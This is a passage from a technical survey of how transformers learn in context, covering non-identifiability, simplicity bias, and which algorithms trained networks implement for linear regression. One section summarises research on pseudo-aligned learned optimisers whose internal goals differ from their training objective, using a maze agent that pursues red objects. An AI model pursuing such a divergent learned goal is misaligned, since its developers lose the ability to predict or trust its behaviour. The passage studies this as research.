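A context with zero probability poses a different problem, because it has no ideal prediction for more data or computation to reveal. Suppose each training coin has either two heads or two tails. A record with one head and one tail is then impossible, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

For the record with 90 heads, a designer can calculate the right answer, test the network on it and add such records to the training data. Adding them doesn't change the ideal rule as long as the next flip after each record comes up heads with the probability the rule gives, because the prediction that minimizes log loss in a context doesn't depend on how often that context occurs. For the impossible record, the designer first has to decide what the answer should be, for example by adding ordinary coins to the prior.

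### A good model of the data that does not learn

*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) proves that a model can fit its training distribution almost perfectly and still fail to learn in context. In statistics, a property is non-identifiable if even unlimited data cannot determine it. The paper extends this idea to properties that can differ between two models whose KL divergence is at most some small $\varepsilon$.

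Their proof starts from a training distribution $p$ that mixes several hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unseen states. Earlier work had shown that under certain assumptions a model that matches $p$ exactly learns from its context, in that its top answer becomes correct when the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model $q_n$ as follows:

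1. Copy $p$ on almost all sequences.
2. On sequences that end in a few-shot prompt with $n$ examples, exchange the probabilities of the two most likely answers, so that the top answer is wrong.
3. Increase $n$. Long prompts of this form become so rare under $p$ that the divergence between $p$ and $q_n$ falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that, for some prompt, $p$ assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to one wrong answer. Swapping these probabilities raises the expected log loss on that prompt by about 1.76. If such prompts make up one millionth of the training contexts, the overall loss rises by less than 0.000002.

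The construction uses a different model for each prompt length, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce such a model. It proves that low loss alone does not imply in-context learning. The result matters less for meta-training than for pretraining on ordinary text, because few-shot prompts are the training data in meta-training, and a model that answered them wrongly would have a high loss. But a meta-trained model could still have a low loss while wrongly answering kinds of prompt that were rare in its training.

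Reizinger and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. These strings obey two rules: the letters occur equally often, and no *a* follows a *b*. A prompt such as *abaa* breaks the second rule, so the training distribution doesn't determine how to continue it. The transformers nevertheless completed 43.7% of such prompts with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, averaged over 20 random seeds. Two further models, trained with extra examples that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour, reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule. Something other than the loss must therefore explain why the original transformers followed it as often as they did.

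### The appeal to simplicity

One reply is that training is more likely to produce some of the rules that fit than others. If the architecture and gradient descent favour simple rules, training has a good chance of producing a designed rule that is simple, and is unlikely to produce contrived rules like $q_n$.

Some evidence supports such a preference. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text dataset that preserved only the statistical relations among small groups of tokens. Using these copies, they showed that a transformer first learns relations among few tokens and continues to learn more complex ones after its progress on the simple ones has levelled off. This result concerns the order of learning, and a bias that training eventually overcomes may not determine the final rule.

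*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* provides more direct evidence. Its model balances fit against complexity to predict whether a transformer will follow a memorising rule or a generalising one. With only three adjustable parameters, the model predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly on three kinds of problem, including under training conditions not used to fit those parameters. However, the researchers specified both rules beforehand, and for a new problem a designer may not know which other rules a transformer could follow.

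A preference for simple explanations can also come from the objective itself. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on tasks of different complexity and found that they chose the simpler explanation when the examples fitted more than one. Bayesian prediction accounts for this. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias between 0 and 1. A particular sequence with five heads and five tails has probability 1/1,024 if the coin is fair and 1/2,772 if the bias is unknown. If both kinds of coin are equally common, the evidence favours the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1, because the more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many other sequences. A network that had learned the designed rule would have this preference even if training itself had no bias towards simple rules.

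*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) tested for an additional preference and found none. The researchers trained transformers on functions built from waves of different frequencies, then worked out which frequencies the predictions implied. With 21 examples, the model identified the highest frequency present and showed no preference among the frequencies below it.

Simplicity also doesn't determine which rule a model learns when two simple rules both fit the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), transformers classify strings of parentheses, either by checking whether the parentheses nest properly or by checking whether the numbers of opening and closing ones are equal. The string ")(" has equal numbers but doesn't nest, so test strings like it, from outside the training distribution, are needed to find out which rule a model has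 learned. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) examines a similar choice in English, between rules based on word order and rules based on sentence structure. It reports that the outcome can vary between training runs and that the training data determine which rule the model's simplicity bias favours.

To rely on simplicity, a designer would need to choose a measure of complexity before looking at the results. The measure would have to predict what networks of different seeds and sizes do on contexts that training did not cover, and it would have to rank the designed rule as simpler than its rivals. The second condition can fail even when the task is to predict coin flips. For biases up to 0.5, the designed rule is a ratio of two integrals with no short formula, whereas $(h+1)/(n+2)$ capped just below one half is easy to compute and nearly as accurate on common records.

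### Comparing trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones

Mikulik and colleagues tested the behaviour and internal structure of meta-trained agents built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which they could compute the optimal solution, with 20 steps per episode. They trained the agents with log loss on the prediction tasks and for reward on the bandit tasks.

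After training, the agents behaved almost exactly like the optimal ones. For each task, ten training runs started differently and ended with nearly the same behaviour. In Mikulik and colleagues' example episodes, the agreement continued to 30 steps, although training episodes had only 20. The comparison used new episodes of the same kind as in training, so it is good evidence of agreement on likely contexts but barely tests unlikely ones. In one prediction task, for example, the coins mostly landed tails, so a sample of 500 episodes would almost never include one in which nearly every flip landed heads.

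Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal structure using the computer science idea of simulation. They treated each agent as a machine whose memory state changes with every input. One machine simulates another if a map between their states preserves both the transitions and the outputs. They gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small network to translate the states of one into those of the other. They then put the translated states into the second agent and checked whether its outputs matched.

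The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but when the trained networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agents, the outputs often differed. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks keep more information than they need. An optimal coin predictor stores only the numbers of heads and tails, so the sequences head–tail–head and tail–head–head leave it in the same state. A trained network may end up in a different state after each sequence, and a map from the predictor's states to the network's cannot send one state to both. Merging the network's two states would not lower the loss, since both give the same predictions.

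The successful direction provides little evidence beyond the match in behaviour. If a network's predictions are nearly optimal and its memory contains enough information to recover the counts, the translation can extract them and the outputs will agree, whatever steps the network takes. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones, probably because a large random network keeps a distinct trace of every input sequence. The failures in the opposite direction are also hard to interpret, because the translation set only a few components of the network's memory and replaced the rest with their averages, which may have disrupted the network.

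Matching behaviour therefore doesn't determine which procedure a model uses. For Markov chains, either of the two kinds of circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced could in principle compute the general rule. Differences in procedure that don't affect current predictions may matter if developers train the model further. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning on another task.

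### Learned goals and learned update rules

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about goals. It considers a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that the network searches for outputs that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Developers choose the training objective, but training selects networks by their outputs, so the internal objective may differ from the training objective and still lead to the same outputs in training. The paper calls such a network pseudo-aligned.

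In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent could learn to go to doors or to red things, since both goals are equally consistent with the training reward. If it later enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may skilfully find its way to a red object. The maze with the blue door is a context with zero probability in training, like the record of one head and one tail from two-sided coins, where the log loss is consistent with any prediction.

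Hubinger and colleagues' argument about simplicity also applies here. They expect that several unintended objectives will usually be simpler than any intended one, because many more unintended objectives fit the training data. A preference for simplicity would then favor an unintended objective, as it might with the capped coin formula.

They also argue that when a proxy has a stable relationship to the objective, training can build the proxy into an optimiser so that it doesn't have to work out the relationship each time. A meta-trained network can likewise build in anything that was constant across its training tasks. This is the correct use of a prior under the training distribution. If the regularity later stops holding, the network may be unable to learn this from its context, since no training task required it to.

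The argument about update rules needs fewer assumptions, because it applies whether or not the network searches or represents an objective. The result is also easier to check. The designed update rule is often a formula or a program, so the developer can compute the right answer, 0.494, and compare the network's prediction with it. Few developers could specify the intended goal of a general-purpose agent as exactly.

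A predictor with the wrong update rule draws the wrong conclusions from its evidence, but this doesn't by itself give it a goal to pursue. An agent could have a sound update rule and the wrong goal, such as reaching red objects. Learning in context would then make it more effective at reaching them in each new maze.

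## Linear regression as a test case: which algorithm is learned

Even when a network's predictions match a known rule, researchers may not know how it computes them. They have a better chance of finding out with linear regression than with most problems, because every plausible procedure has a formula. They can compute what a gradient step, ridge regression or least squares would predict from a prompt and compare the results with the network's output. In the simplest networks, they can also identify the procedure from the weights.

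### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains $n$ examples whose answers follow $y_i=w_\star^\top x_i$ for some hidden coefficients $w_\star$. A learner can look for them by reducing the average squared error

$$R(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^\top x_i-y_i\big)^2 .$$

At $w=0$ the gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives the coefficients $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is

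$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The attention unit from the background section, which compares inputs and reads out answers, can compute this sum if we remove the softmax, a variant called linear attention. The unit then averages the answers using the raw scores $x_i^\top x$ as weights and multiplies the result by $\eta$. This construction dates from 2022 and shows only that suitable parameters exist.

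A fixed step size can't suit every prompt. With a single input variable and a true coefficient of 3, a step of $\eta=0.4$ on the examples $(2,6)$ and $(1,3)$ gives $\frac{0.4}{2}(12+3)=3$, which is exactly right. For $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, the same step gives only 1.2. The correct step size is the inverse of the average squared input, which changes from prompt to prompt, but $\eta$ is stored in the weights, so training can only produce a compromise value.

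### What training puts in place of the step size

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which compromise minimises the training loss. They considered one layer of linear attention, noiseless answers, independent coefficients with variance 1, and normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. The best weights replace $\eta$ with a matrix $A$:

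$$\hat y(x)=x^\top A\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i\Big),\qquad A=\Big[\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Sigma+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}I\Big]^{-1},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the input variances.

A short calculation explains the formula. Let $S=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ be the covariance within one particular prompt. The average in the large brackets is then $Sw_\star$, and the expected squared error is smallest at $A=\Sigma\,(\mathbb{E}[S^2])^{-1}$. For normally distributed inputs,

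$$\mathbb{E}[S^2]=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Sigma^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}\Sigma ,$$

which gives the matrix above. The terms in $1/n$ come from the variation of $S$ between prompts, which is larger when prompts are short.

A matrix that rescales a gradient step in this way is a preconditioner. It takes larger steps in directions where the inputs vary little, because those directions contribute little to the gradient. Suppose one input has variance 1 and another has variance 0.01. In very long prompts, the ideal multiplier for the second input is 100. The formula gives 91 for prompts of 1,000 examples, 50 for 100 examples and only 8.9 for 10. With few examples, a large multiplier would also magnify chance variation in the prompt, so the formula keeps it smaller, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

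*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) reached a similar result for a different data distribution. A plain gradient step is optimal when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a preconditioned step is optimal otherwise. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) extends the analysis from optimal weights to trained ones, proving that training reaches a global minimum from a suitable random starting point even though the loss is not convex. The proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss over all tasks. According to Ahn and colleagues, this global minimum has the same structure as theirs.

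A designer can therefore calculate this network's learned rule before training. But it is only the best rule that one layer of linear attention can represent, and it is a poor one. For $d$ inputs of equal variance, $A$ reduces to the single number $n/(n+d+1)$. On a scale where always guessing zero scores 1, the remaining error is

$$\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}.$$

With 20 inputs, the error of one gradient step is 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.02 and 0.0006 on the same kind of problem, so it must use a considerably better method than one gradient step.

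The matrix also remains fitted to the training conditions. A network trained with 20 inputs and 20 examples has a multiplier of 20/41. Even with unlimited examples in the prompt, it would estimate every coefficient at about 49% of its true value. Zhang and colleagues showed that the rule can also fail when the covariance of the inputs changes.

The rule can keep the same form when a nonlinear function is applied to the scores. Ahn and colleagues analysed attention that sets negative scores to zero, under an added restriction on the weights. For inputs of equal variance, the optimum is again a single multiplier, but it approaches 2 instead of 1 as prompts get longer. This is because about half the examples have negative scores and are ignored, so the rest must be given twice the weight. Softmax attention is harder to analyse. In earlier experiments that Ahn and colleagues cite, it generally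 did worse than linear attention on this problem and needed more attention units to match it.

The matrix can store facts about the tasks as well as the inputs. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, trained the same predictor to separate two groups of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The centres differ between tasks, but all lie in a shared $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. The average of $y_ix_i$ estimates $\mu$ with noise in all $d$ directions, and a suitable matrix can suppress the noise in the $d-k$ directions outside the subspace. Magen and Vardi proved that after gradient descent on enough tasks, the network needs about $k/R^4$ examples of a new task, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $R$ is the length of $\mu$. A learner trained only on the new task needs at least the order of $d/R^4$. If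 the inputs have 1,000 dimensions and the centres lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, the network needs roughly a hundredth as many examples.

### Comparing deeper transformers with known estimators

For full transformers, nobody has a formula for the trained weights, so Akyürek and colleagues compared behaviour. They used the squared prediction difference from the background section together with a second measure, the implicit linear weight difference. To compute it, they gave a rule $\mathcal{A}$ a dataset $D$ and many further inputs $x'_i$, recorded its predictions, and fitted a linear function to them:

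$$\hat w_{\mathcal{A}}=\arg\min_w\sum_i\big(\mathcal{A}(D)(x'_i)-w^\top x'_i\big)^2 .$$

The measure averages $\lVert\hat w_{\mathcal{A}_1}-\hat w_{\mathcal{A}_2}\rVert^2$ over datasets. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and both rules are linear in the new input, it equals the squared prediction difference. A gap between the two measures would therefore suggest that the network's predictions are not linear in the new input.

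The main network had 16 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on noiseless problems with eight inputs and 40 examples. The candidates were least squares, ridge regression with various penalties, a single gradient step on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples in turn, and two versions of nearest-neighbour prediction. At almost any number of examples, the network differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures, after scaling by the number of inputs. The other candidates fitted clearly worse, and nearest neighbours fitted worst.

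With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Least squares conventionally picks the shortest, and the network's predictions matched that choice. Akyürek and colleagues suggested a Bayesian explanation. The training coefficients came from a normal distribution centred on zero, which made shorter vectors more likely, and the shortest vector that fits is the average of all the vectors that fit, weighted by their probability.

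They tested this by adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the answers and drawing the coefficients with variance $\tau^2$. The optimal predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. For every combination of variances they tried, this was the ridge penalty that best described the network.

Smaller networks followed other rules. A one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though even that fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even though the data contained no noise, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Widening the network produced a similar progression. With eight inputs, ridge-like behaviour appeared once the vector at each position had at least 16 numbers, and with 16 inputs it took 32.

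The middle stage may owe its name to the list of candidates. Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares estimate in a direction of variance $s$ by the factor $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. Gradient descent that stops after $t$ steps from zero shrinks it by

$$1-(1-\eta s)^t .$$

Both factors are near 1 where the inputs vary a lot and near 0 where they vary little. The candidates did not include gradient descent with several steps on all the examples, so a shallow network that took three such steps could well have matched ridge regression most closely.

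### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Stacking layers of linear attention gives several gradient steps. Ahn and colleagues describe how this works when each layer may change only the answers and not the inputs:

1. The first layer computes a prediction for every example and subtracts it from that example's answer, leaving the residual.
2. The next layer applies the same formula to the residuals, which amounts to a gradient step from the current coefficients.
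3. The query starts with 0 in place of an answer, so the subtractions accumulate there, and the final prediction is the accumulated number with its sign reversed.

After $L$ layers, the network has taken $L$ preconditioned steps. Each layer $\ell$ has its own matrix $A_\ell$, and the steps are

$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell-A_\ell\nabla R(w_\ell).$$

Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If the largest variance in the prompt is 1 and the step size is 1, the error in a direction of variance $s$ shrinks by the factor $1-s$ per step. Newton's method avoids the problem by using the inverse of the covariance $S$. An iterative version finds the inverse by repeated multiplication:

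$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\Big(\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i\Big).$$

Each iteration of Newton's method squares the remaining error factor. Starting from $M_0=\eta I$, $k$ iterations give exactly the same coefficients as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$. The table shows how many iterations each method needs to reduce the error in the weakest direction to 1%.

| Smallest variance, if the largest is 1 | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
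|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 13 |

A network with a dozen layers cannot run 459 steps if each step takes one layer. Well-chosen step sizes that vary between layers reduce the number of steps, but it still grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest variance, whereas the number of Newton iterations grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Published constructions therefore need many layers. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, built a transformer that carries out ridge regression by gradient descent. For a variance ratio of 100 and almost no penalty, their formula gives a depth of over 900 layers to keep the error within 1% of the largest possible prediction.

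Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that transformers learn Newton's method. They read predictions from each layer of trained transformers and found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient descent steps that best matched them. The number of Newton iterations rose steadily with depth, by about three per middle layer, while the number of gradient steps grew exponentially. The transformers learned well from inputs with very unequal variances, on which gradient descent performs poorly. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton iterations with $k$ plus a constant number of layers.

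The evidence for gradient steps comes from smaller networks whose weights researchers can inspect. Ahn and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer on problems with five inputs and 20 examples. The inputs had variances between 0.0625 and 1 along different directions, and the coefficients were larger where the variance was smaller. Averaged over five runs, the loss fell almost to zero, and each layer's matrix $A_\ell$ became proportional to the inverse input covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. The network had therefore learned preconditioned gradient steps. Plain gradient descent would have produced matrices proportional to the identity.

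Ahn and colleagues liken this algorithm to Newton's method, but Newton's method computes $S^{-1}$ from the current prompt, whereas this algorithm uses $\Sigma^{-1}$, which describes the average prompt and is stored in the weights. The stored matrix corrects for inequalities that all the training tasks share, but not for those that arise by chance in one short prompt.

In a second experiment, the layers could also change the inputs. The trained network then used an algorithm that is called GD++ when the inputs have equal variance. Each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input $x$ with $(I-\gamma S)x$, where $\gamma$ is a learned number. This changes a variance of $s$ to $s(1-\gamma s)^2$. If $\gamma=0.5$, variances of 1 and 0.25 become 0.25 and 0.19, which are much closer together. The step sizes grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because larger steps are safe once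 the variances are more equal.

In GD++, the new covariance is a cubic function of the old one, so its degree triples with every layer. After three layers, the prediction error is a polynomial of degree 13 in $S$, while three plain gradient steps give degree 3. A network whose layers all take gradient steps can therefore gain accuracy at an exponential rate with depth, the pattern Fu and colleagues took as a sign of Newton's method. The layer-by-layer match is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but it does not show that the network uses the Newton formula rather than another fast method.

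The theory is also less complete for deep networks than for a single layer. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the optimum only under restrictions on the weights. For more layers, they proved that the algorithms above correspond to points where the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. There can be several such points, and they did not prove that training ends at these ones, though the near-zero loss in their experiments suggests that it did.

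### What probes add

Comparing final predictions cannot show which algorithm a large transformer uses to match least squares, because the candidates converge to the same solution. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, since every step is a linear combination of their input vectors. Newton's method converges to the same vector, as does ridge regression when its penalty shrinks to zero.

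Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results inside a network trained on problems with four inputs. They trained probes to recover the moment vector $\sum_i y_ix_i$ and the least-squares coefficients from its activations. The moment vector became readable at around layer 7 and the coefficients at around layer 12, the order in which a program would compute them. Neither was readable from the input layer. Probes recovered the moment vector much less well from a control network, which had learned a single fixed linear function and so did not have to learn from its context.

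This is good evidence that the network fits a linear model inside its activations, but weak evidence about which algorithm it uses. One gradient step, ridge regression and Newton's method all use the moment vector and all produce coefficients. A sharper test would look for something that only one of them computes. For example, gradient descent carries a list of $d$ coefficients from step to step, while Newton's method in the form above carries the $d\times d$ matrix $M_k$.

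The probes also had to be small neural networks, because linear ones did worse. A linear probe could read these quantities from the hand-built constructions of Akyürek and colleagues, so the trained network at least stores them differently. The network widths also suggest a difference. The construction for ridge regression updates an inverse matrix one example at a time and needs a number of entries per position that grows with $d^2$, while trained networks behaved like ridge regression with only $2d$ entries per position. They may spread a matrix over several positions or never form one.

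### Choosing an algorithm from the context

A single estimator is often not enough. If some training tasks have little noise and others have a lot, no fixed ridge penalty suits both. Bai and colleagues proved that one transformer can adapt its method to the prompt. They call this in-context algorithm selection and constructed two mechanisms for it.

In the first mechanism, the network sets aside some of the examples for validation and runs several algorithms side by side on the rest, such as ridge regression with different penalties. Three more layers measure each algorithm's error on the validation examples and output either the predictor with the lowest error or a blend of predictors whose errors are close to the lowest. In the second mechanism, the network tests the data before choosing an algorithm. One attention layer with six units can check whether every answer is 0 or 1. If so, the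 network runs logistic regression, a standard classification method. Otherwise, it runs least squares.

Bai and colleagues then trained 12-layer transformers to see whether such behaviour arises without hand-set weights. Each prompt had 20 inputs and 20 examples, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The ideal ridge penalty is 0.01 when the noise level is 0.1, and 0.25 when it is 0.5. At both of these levels, the trained network came close to ridge regression with the ideal penalty. Networks trained on only one of the two levels did well at that level and worse at the other. A network trained on both regression and classification also came close to the best standard method for each.

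These networks may not select anything. The ideal predictor for mixed noise levels is an average,

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_k p(\sigma_k\mid D)\,\hat y_k(x),$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the ridge prediction for noise level $\sigma_k$. As the examples reveal the noise level, one term comes to dominate, and the result looks like a choice. Training on squared error already pushes the network towards this average. Bai and colleagues proved that their validation mechanism comes within the order of $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$ of the ideal loss for $K$ noise levels, so in long prompts the two procedures make nearly the same predictions. At the size of the experiment, the bound hardly restricts the network. For four levels and 20 examples, the expression is 0.41 before any constant factor, while guessing zero every time would give a loss of about 0.5 at the lowest noise level.

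Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, tested the idea of selection on classification tasks. They generated three types of task, each best learned by a different known method. MatchNet compares the new item with every example, ProtoNet compares it with the average of each class, and a conditional neural process (CNP) condenses all the examples into one vector. A transformer trained on one type of task drew the same boundaries between classes as the best method for that type. A transformer trained on all three types performed about as well on each as the best method for that type. None of the three methods did this when trained on the mixture.

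The results so far are consistent with a network that picks the right method for each prompt. Wu and colleagues then gave the transformer a fourth type of task, in which a point's class depends on whether it lies within a certain distance of the origin. They argue that none of the three methods can do better than guessing on this task, so more examples would not help a network that only chose among them. The transformer's accuracy rose with more examples, although it stayed below the optimum.

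Wu and colleagues also changed the distribution of the inputs while keeping the three familiar types of task. Accuracy fell as the change grew, whereas they would expect a network that truly selects among the three methods to be unaffected. They conclude that the network learns a "data-dependent optimal" algorithm, one that is optimal for the training distribution and has no guarantee elsewhere. The result on the fourth task type rules out a choice among exactly those three methods. The drop in accuracy on changed inputs is weaker evidence, because a network that approximates the three methods only on familiar inputs would also get worse. Neither experiment involved regression, so neither shows what the networks of Bai and colleagues do with mixed noise.

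The distinction affects how much testing a model needs. If a network chose from a list of known algorithms, a designer would only need to check the list and the choice. A data-dependent rule can improve on an unfamiliar task, as it did here, but no formula gives the right answer to compare its output with.

### Does any of this apply to language models?

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected to extending these results to language models. The constructions use hand-set weights with properties that the weights of real language models lack. The supporting experiments train networks directly on in-context regression, while language models acquire in-context learning by training on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, by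 giving it examples in the prompt and by training it on them. The two methods affected its outputs differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples.

The formula for one gradient step is a sum over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. A model whose answers change when someone reorders the examples cannot be computing that sum.

The objection can be partly answered, because nobody has to set the weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues proved that training finds the optimal weights for one layer of linear attention, and Ahn and colleagues started their three-layer experiments from random matrices. Ahn and colleagues also cite evidence that common optimisers behave very similarly on linear transformers trained on regression and on practical transformers trained on language, so the small model may be a good proxy. But this similarity is in how the models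 train, and two networks can train in similar ways without learning the same algorithm.

Wu and colleagues describe linear transformers on linear regression as far removed from real applications, but note that no more complex setting offers an equally clear account. The results apply directly to a network meta-trained on regression tasks, because its training objective is the one in the theorems. To find out how a pretrained language model updates on the examples in a prompt, a developer has to test that model.

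## Narrowing the rule by supervising its steps or fixing the architecture

A loss on final answers is equally low for every procedure that produces them, so minimizing it doesn't train a network to use gradient descent rather than Newton's method. A designer who wants a particular procedure can give the network a target for each intermediate step, or build part of the computation into the network so that training cannot change it.

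### Supervising each gradient step

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, trained a transformer to write out intermediate estimates while solving noiseless linear regression. Each problem has $n$ examples, $d$ independent inputs of variance 1 and hidden coefficients $w^\star$. The network outputs an estimate of $w^\star$, adds it to the context, and processes the extended context to produce the next estimate. This resembles chain of thought, in which a language model writes down intermediate reasoning before its answer.

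The teacher is gradient descent from $w_0=0$:

$$w_i=w_{i-1}-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(w_{i-1}^\top x_j-y_j\big)\,x_j .$$

During training, the context $Z_i$ holds the examples and the teacher's estimates up to $w_i$, and the network has to produce the next one. Slightly simplified, the loss is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big\lVert \hat w(Z_i)-w_{i+1}\big\rVert^2,\qquad w_{k+1}=w^\star,$$

where $\hat w(Z_i)$ is the network's estimate. Only the last target is the true answer.

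If the network, a single layer of linear attention, has to answer at once, its best rule is the single gradient step from the previous section, which leaves 35% of the squared error with 10 inputs and 20 examples. The same layer can take more steps if it writes down its estimates, with one gradient step per estimate. Huang and colleagues proved that a number of steps proportional to $\log d$ then makes the error very small, and that gradient flow on this loss finds suitable weights. The proof assumes that there are considerably more examples than inputs and that the weights the construction does not use start at zero. In experiments with random starting weights, the trained weights still had the predicted pattern. The error was close to zero with 10 steps and fell further with up to 40.

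At inference, the network takes its own estimates as input instead of the teacher's, so small errors could build up. Huang and colleagues proved that they do not, because each gradient step moves the estimate towards the solution, whatever its current value.

The same property extends the guarantee beyond the training data. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta s$, so the error shrinks whenever $s$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$. The trained network is accurate for input distributions that stay within this range by some margin. With $\eta=0.4$, the variance can be nearly 5, although every training input had variance 1. A developer can also let the network take more steps than it did in training.

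### Gradient descent turns into the heavy-ball method

The designed rule may not last if training continues with a different objective. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, began with the same kind of supervision and then removed the teacher. In the second stage, the network generates all $T$ estimates itself, and the loss compares each one with the true coefficients:

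$$\frac{1}{2T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert w_t-w^\star\rVert^2 .$$

The network stopped following gradient descent and moved to a close approximation of the heavy-ball method, which no teacher had shown it. With $R$ the average squared error from the previous section, the two updates are

$$\text{gradient descent:}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla R(w_t),$$

$$\text{heavy ball:}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla R(w_t)+\beta_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

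The last term repeats a fraction of the previous move, as if the estimate had momentum.

Suppose there is one input with an average square of 0.5 and a true coefficient of 8, so that $\nabla R(w)=0.5\,(w-8)$, and that $\eta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are all 0.5. Starting from 0, gradient descent and heavy ball both move to 2. Gradient descent then adds a quarter of the remaining distance of 6 and reaches 3.5. Heavy ball adds the same 1.5 plus half of its previous move, and reaches 4.5.

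| Step | Gradient descent | Heavy ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 6.63 |
| 4 | 5.47 | 8.03 |

With a single input, a larger step size would work as well as momentum. Momentum helps when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, because no single step size suits every direction.

Cai and Cao proved that in the second half of the sequence, the network's step $t+1$ comes close to step $t$ of the heavy-ball method with the best possible coefficients. The theorem's conditions are demanding, since the number of steps grows only as the fourth root of $\log d$, and guaranteeing a relative squared distance of 0.1 requires more than a trillion inputs, ignoring constant factors. A distance of 0.5 is much easier to guarantee and still implies faster convergence than the teacher's. In experiments with 12 or 16 inputs, twice as many examples and 24 steps,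 the network closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method.

The second loss explains the change. After $t$ gradient steps, a direction of variance $s$ retains the fraction $(1-\eta s)^t$ of its error. Heavy ball replaces this with another polynomial of degree $t$, and the best coefficients minimize its average size over the variances that occur in training. The new rule therefore fits the training distribution more closely than the teacher did.

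For large problems with twice as many examples as inputs, the best two heavy-ball steps leave 14% of the squared error on average, compared with 23% for two gradient steps with $\eta=0.5$. But in a direction where a prompt's inputs have variance 3.5, which almost never happens in training, two heavy-ball steps with the same coefficients would double the error, and further steps would increase it. Gradient descent would still remove a quarter of the error at every step. A developer who had checked the network after the first stage and relied on the range from 0 to $2/\eta$ would wrongly expect the final model to reduce the error in this direction.

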